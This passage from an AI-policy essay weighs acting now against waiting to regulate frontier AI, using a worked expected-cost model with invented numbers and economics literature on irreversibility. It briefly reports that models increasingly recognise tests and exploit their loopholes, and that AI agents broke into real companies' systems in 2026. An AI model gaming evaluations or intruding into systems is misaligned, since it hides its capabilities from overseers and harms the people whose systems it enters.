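Delay creates option value only under certain conditions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says there must be uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, adds that there must be a credible right to act later. A government that kept a register of AI chips would gain little if no official had the authority to use it, and some of the national security professionals described this lack of authority.

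### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The 2025 edition describes the second danger more strongly. In a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote, it warns that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities leap suddenly.

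Waiting may not bring better evidence, although the dilemma assumes it will. According to the 2026 edition, models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that produce evidence, such as reporting accidents and giving outside researchers access. These policies make waiting more informative and are useful whether or not strict limits later prove necessary.

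### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much the chance of being too late should matter. In the model, a government can act now or wait a year. Acting means setting up the tools it would need to restrain AI later, such as chip tracking and legal powers.

- c is the cost of acting.
- L is the loss if restraint proves necessary and is unavailable, beyond what restraint itself would have cost.
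- q is the chance that restraint proves necessary.
- h is the chance that an open window closes during the year.
- w is the chance that the window has already closed.

Assume that acting now keeps an open window open, and that the year reveals whether restraint is necessary and still possible. A government that acts now pays c for certain, and suffers L only if restraint is necessary and the window had already closed:

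Expected cost of acting now = c + wqL

A government that waits pays c only if it learns that restraint is both necessary and possible. It suffers L if restraint is necessary and the window has closed, either before the year began or during it:

Expected cost of waiting = (1 − w)q(1 − h)c + (1 − w)qhL + wqL

Acting now is therefore better when

c × [1 − (1 − w)q(1 − h)] < (1 − w)qhL

The term wqL has dropped out because, if it is already too late, the government suffers the same loss whatever it does. The choice therefore depends on how likely it is that there is still time.

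The table shows the most it is worth giving up to act now, as a share of L, given a 10 percent chance that restraint will prove necessary.

| Chance that an open window closes this year | Certainly still open | 50% chance it has closed | 90% chance it has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

In the middle row, a 50 percent chance that it is already too late cuts the amount worth paying from about 2.2 to 1.0 percent of L. If acting had only a 50 percent chance of keeping the window open, the effect would be similar, with the amount falling from 2.2 to about 1.1 percent.

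The assumption about learning may make waiting look better than it is. If the government learned nothing during the year, waiting would only postpone the spending, and the government might lose its chance to act. A government that expects to act next year whatever happens should therefore act now.

The model is easy to abuse if L is enormous. With the middle row's numbers and an L of $100 trillion, a government that was 90 percent sure it was too late should still spend up to about $200 billion. Someone who values human survival even more highly could justify almost any expense. But the same arithmetic gives great weight to a small chance that the government's action causes a permanent disaster, so a fair calculation has to include the extreme harms that could follow from either acting or not acting.

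### When the early step is the one that can't be undone

Early rules can also be irreversible. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting early. But a policy can also commit society to spending it can't recover, such as spending on equipment to clean the smoke from power stations, which favours waiting.

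In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always led to more delay, even in an example where the pollutant never disappeared by itself. Making the pollutant's level four times as unpredictable raised the amount that justified action from 6.74 to 16.21 million tons. The economist Charles Sims writes that the irreversibility of policy costs often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of environmental damage.

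This is a serious challenge to the view that uncertainty automatically favours early restraint. But Pindyck's result depends on society never recovering any of the policy's cost, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme. It also depends on a short delay adding only a little pollution. That resembles the gradual spread of chips and better algorithms, but not the training of a dangerous model, which someone could finish during the delay.

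For AI, the most important irreversible harm from acting may be political. Howard fears that licensing would permanently concentrate power, and c should include that risk. Suppose a rule costs 0.5 percent of L to run and has a 5 percent chance of doing lasting political harm equal to 20 percent of L. Its total expected cost is 1.5 percent of L. With the middle row's numbers, the rule is worth having if the window is certainly open, but not if there is an even chance that it has closed. With a 10 percent chance of lasting harm, the total would be 2.5 percent of L, and the government should wait in either case.

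Disagreement about the cost of acting can matter as much as disagreement about the danger. Barnett wants governments to require new AI chips to report their location through a mechanism nobody can switch off, and to steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips. He stresses that these measures would not halt AI development and says they would cost relatively little today, but he doesn't estimate the cost. Howard cites a researcher's warning that enforcing rules exhaustively through hardware would mean policing what people do on their personal computers.

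Barnett's plan exempts small clusters of chips, so it would not cover home computers until algorithmic progress forced governments to lower the limit. Howard's objection is therefore weak against the plan's first few years but stronger against keeping it for decades.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, suggests asking whether an action's effects would fade on their own and whether people could reverse them if they tried. A duty to report accidents does well on both counts, because a legislature can repeal it and companies will then stop reporting. A licensing system does worse, because the companies that hold licences may grow powerful enough to defend it. This is a reason to follow Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

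### Learning by building and learning by waiting

Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whether or not the town controls its pollution. They admit in a footnote that the case for control is weaker if letting the pollution continue would teach people something useful. This matters for AI because researchers learn a great deal about models by building them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in their model. Building more of a technology reveals its effects but risks irreversible harm, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. They think the 2023 call to pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot.

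They wrote this in early June 2026, weeks before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Those incidents don't refute the judgement, because they did limited damage and researchers learned something from them that a pause would have delayed. But a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A company may know more than the regulator, and it may be more willing to take risks because it gains more from success or bears less of the harm. If such a company still chooses to stay below the cap, its caution also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other policy does better in the worst case. But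 the model has no foreign rival, and they leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Their result concerns how businesses use a technology, so it supports limits on deployment more directly than limits on research.

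Even a successful delay helps only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devoted all its compute to safety, this would take about 17 of the 30 months available.

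If safety research turned out to be less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule. It has to make them before knowing how productive the research is, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The scenario is only as reliable as the judgements behind it, but it shows that a government could act while it still had the chance and yet not gain enough time.

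### Claims that change the outcome

A claim that it is too late can make itself true. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and 65 senators would support it if they thought it could still help. If a famous scientist convinces ten of them that it is too late, the bill fails with 55 votes. The scientist then appears to have been right, even though the law might have worked.

A warning that time is running out can prompt people to act in time. Suppose 57 senators support a bill, too few to pass it, and a scientist persuades five more that this is the last chance. The bill passes, but if no disaster follows, critics may call the warning a false alarm. Something similar happened with the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers spent years repairing old software, little went wrong, and people then argued about whether the danger had been real.

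Whether some claims that it is too late are true doesn't depend on what people believe. For example, DeepSeek's R1 will remain public regardless. But claims about politics can be self-fulfilling, because a government that is sure its rival will refuse a deal may never offer one. Conditional forecasts can reduce this problem, because they estimate the chance that restraint would succeed if governments tried it.

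Climate campaigners face a similar difficulty, since telling people that dangerous warming is unavoidable could make them either give up or act. But less warming is still better than more, so effort remains worthwhile after the world has missed a target. People who worry about AI because of cyberattacks or fraud can likewise still reduce the harm, while those who worry only because it might cause extinction have no partial success to aim for and may give up more easily.

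In principle, an experiment could show which effect is larger for AI. Researchers could tell similar groups of voters or AI company staff that the chance to influence AI has passed, will soon pass, or remains open. They would have to record what people did, such as whether they contacted a legislator, because frightened people may either act or give up.

### What each side would have to show

Anyone who argues that it is too late to act has to show this for a particular measure, and the less burdensome the measure, the more certain they need to be. With the middle row's numbers, a step whose burden equals 1 percent of L stops being worthwhile once the chance that it is too late exceeds about 52 percent. For a step whose burden is 0.1 percent of L, that chance would have to exceed 95 percent. Believing it is too late for a worldwide halt is therefore a poor reason to oppose accident reporting.

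Someone who wants to wait needs evidence that the window will stay open. If the window is certainly open today, waiting a year to take the step that costs 1 percent is better only if the chance of the window closing in that year is below about 9 percent. Someone who wants to wait also has to say what the government will learn in that year and how it will be able to use what it learns.

Someone who wants to act now has to show that their proposed measure would preserve the ability to shape frontier AI development, and that its expense and harms, including any lasting political harm, are low enough. For chip tracking, that means estimating what it would cost manufacturers and buyers, and proposing legal limits on how governments could use the data.
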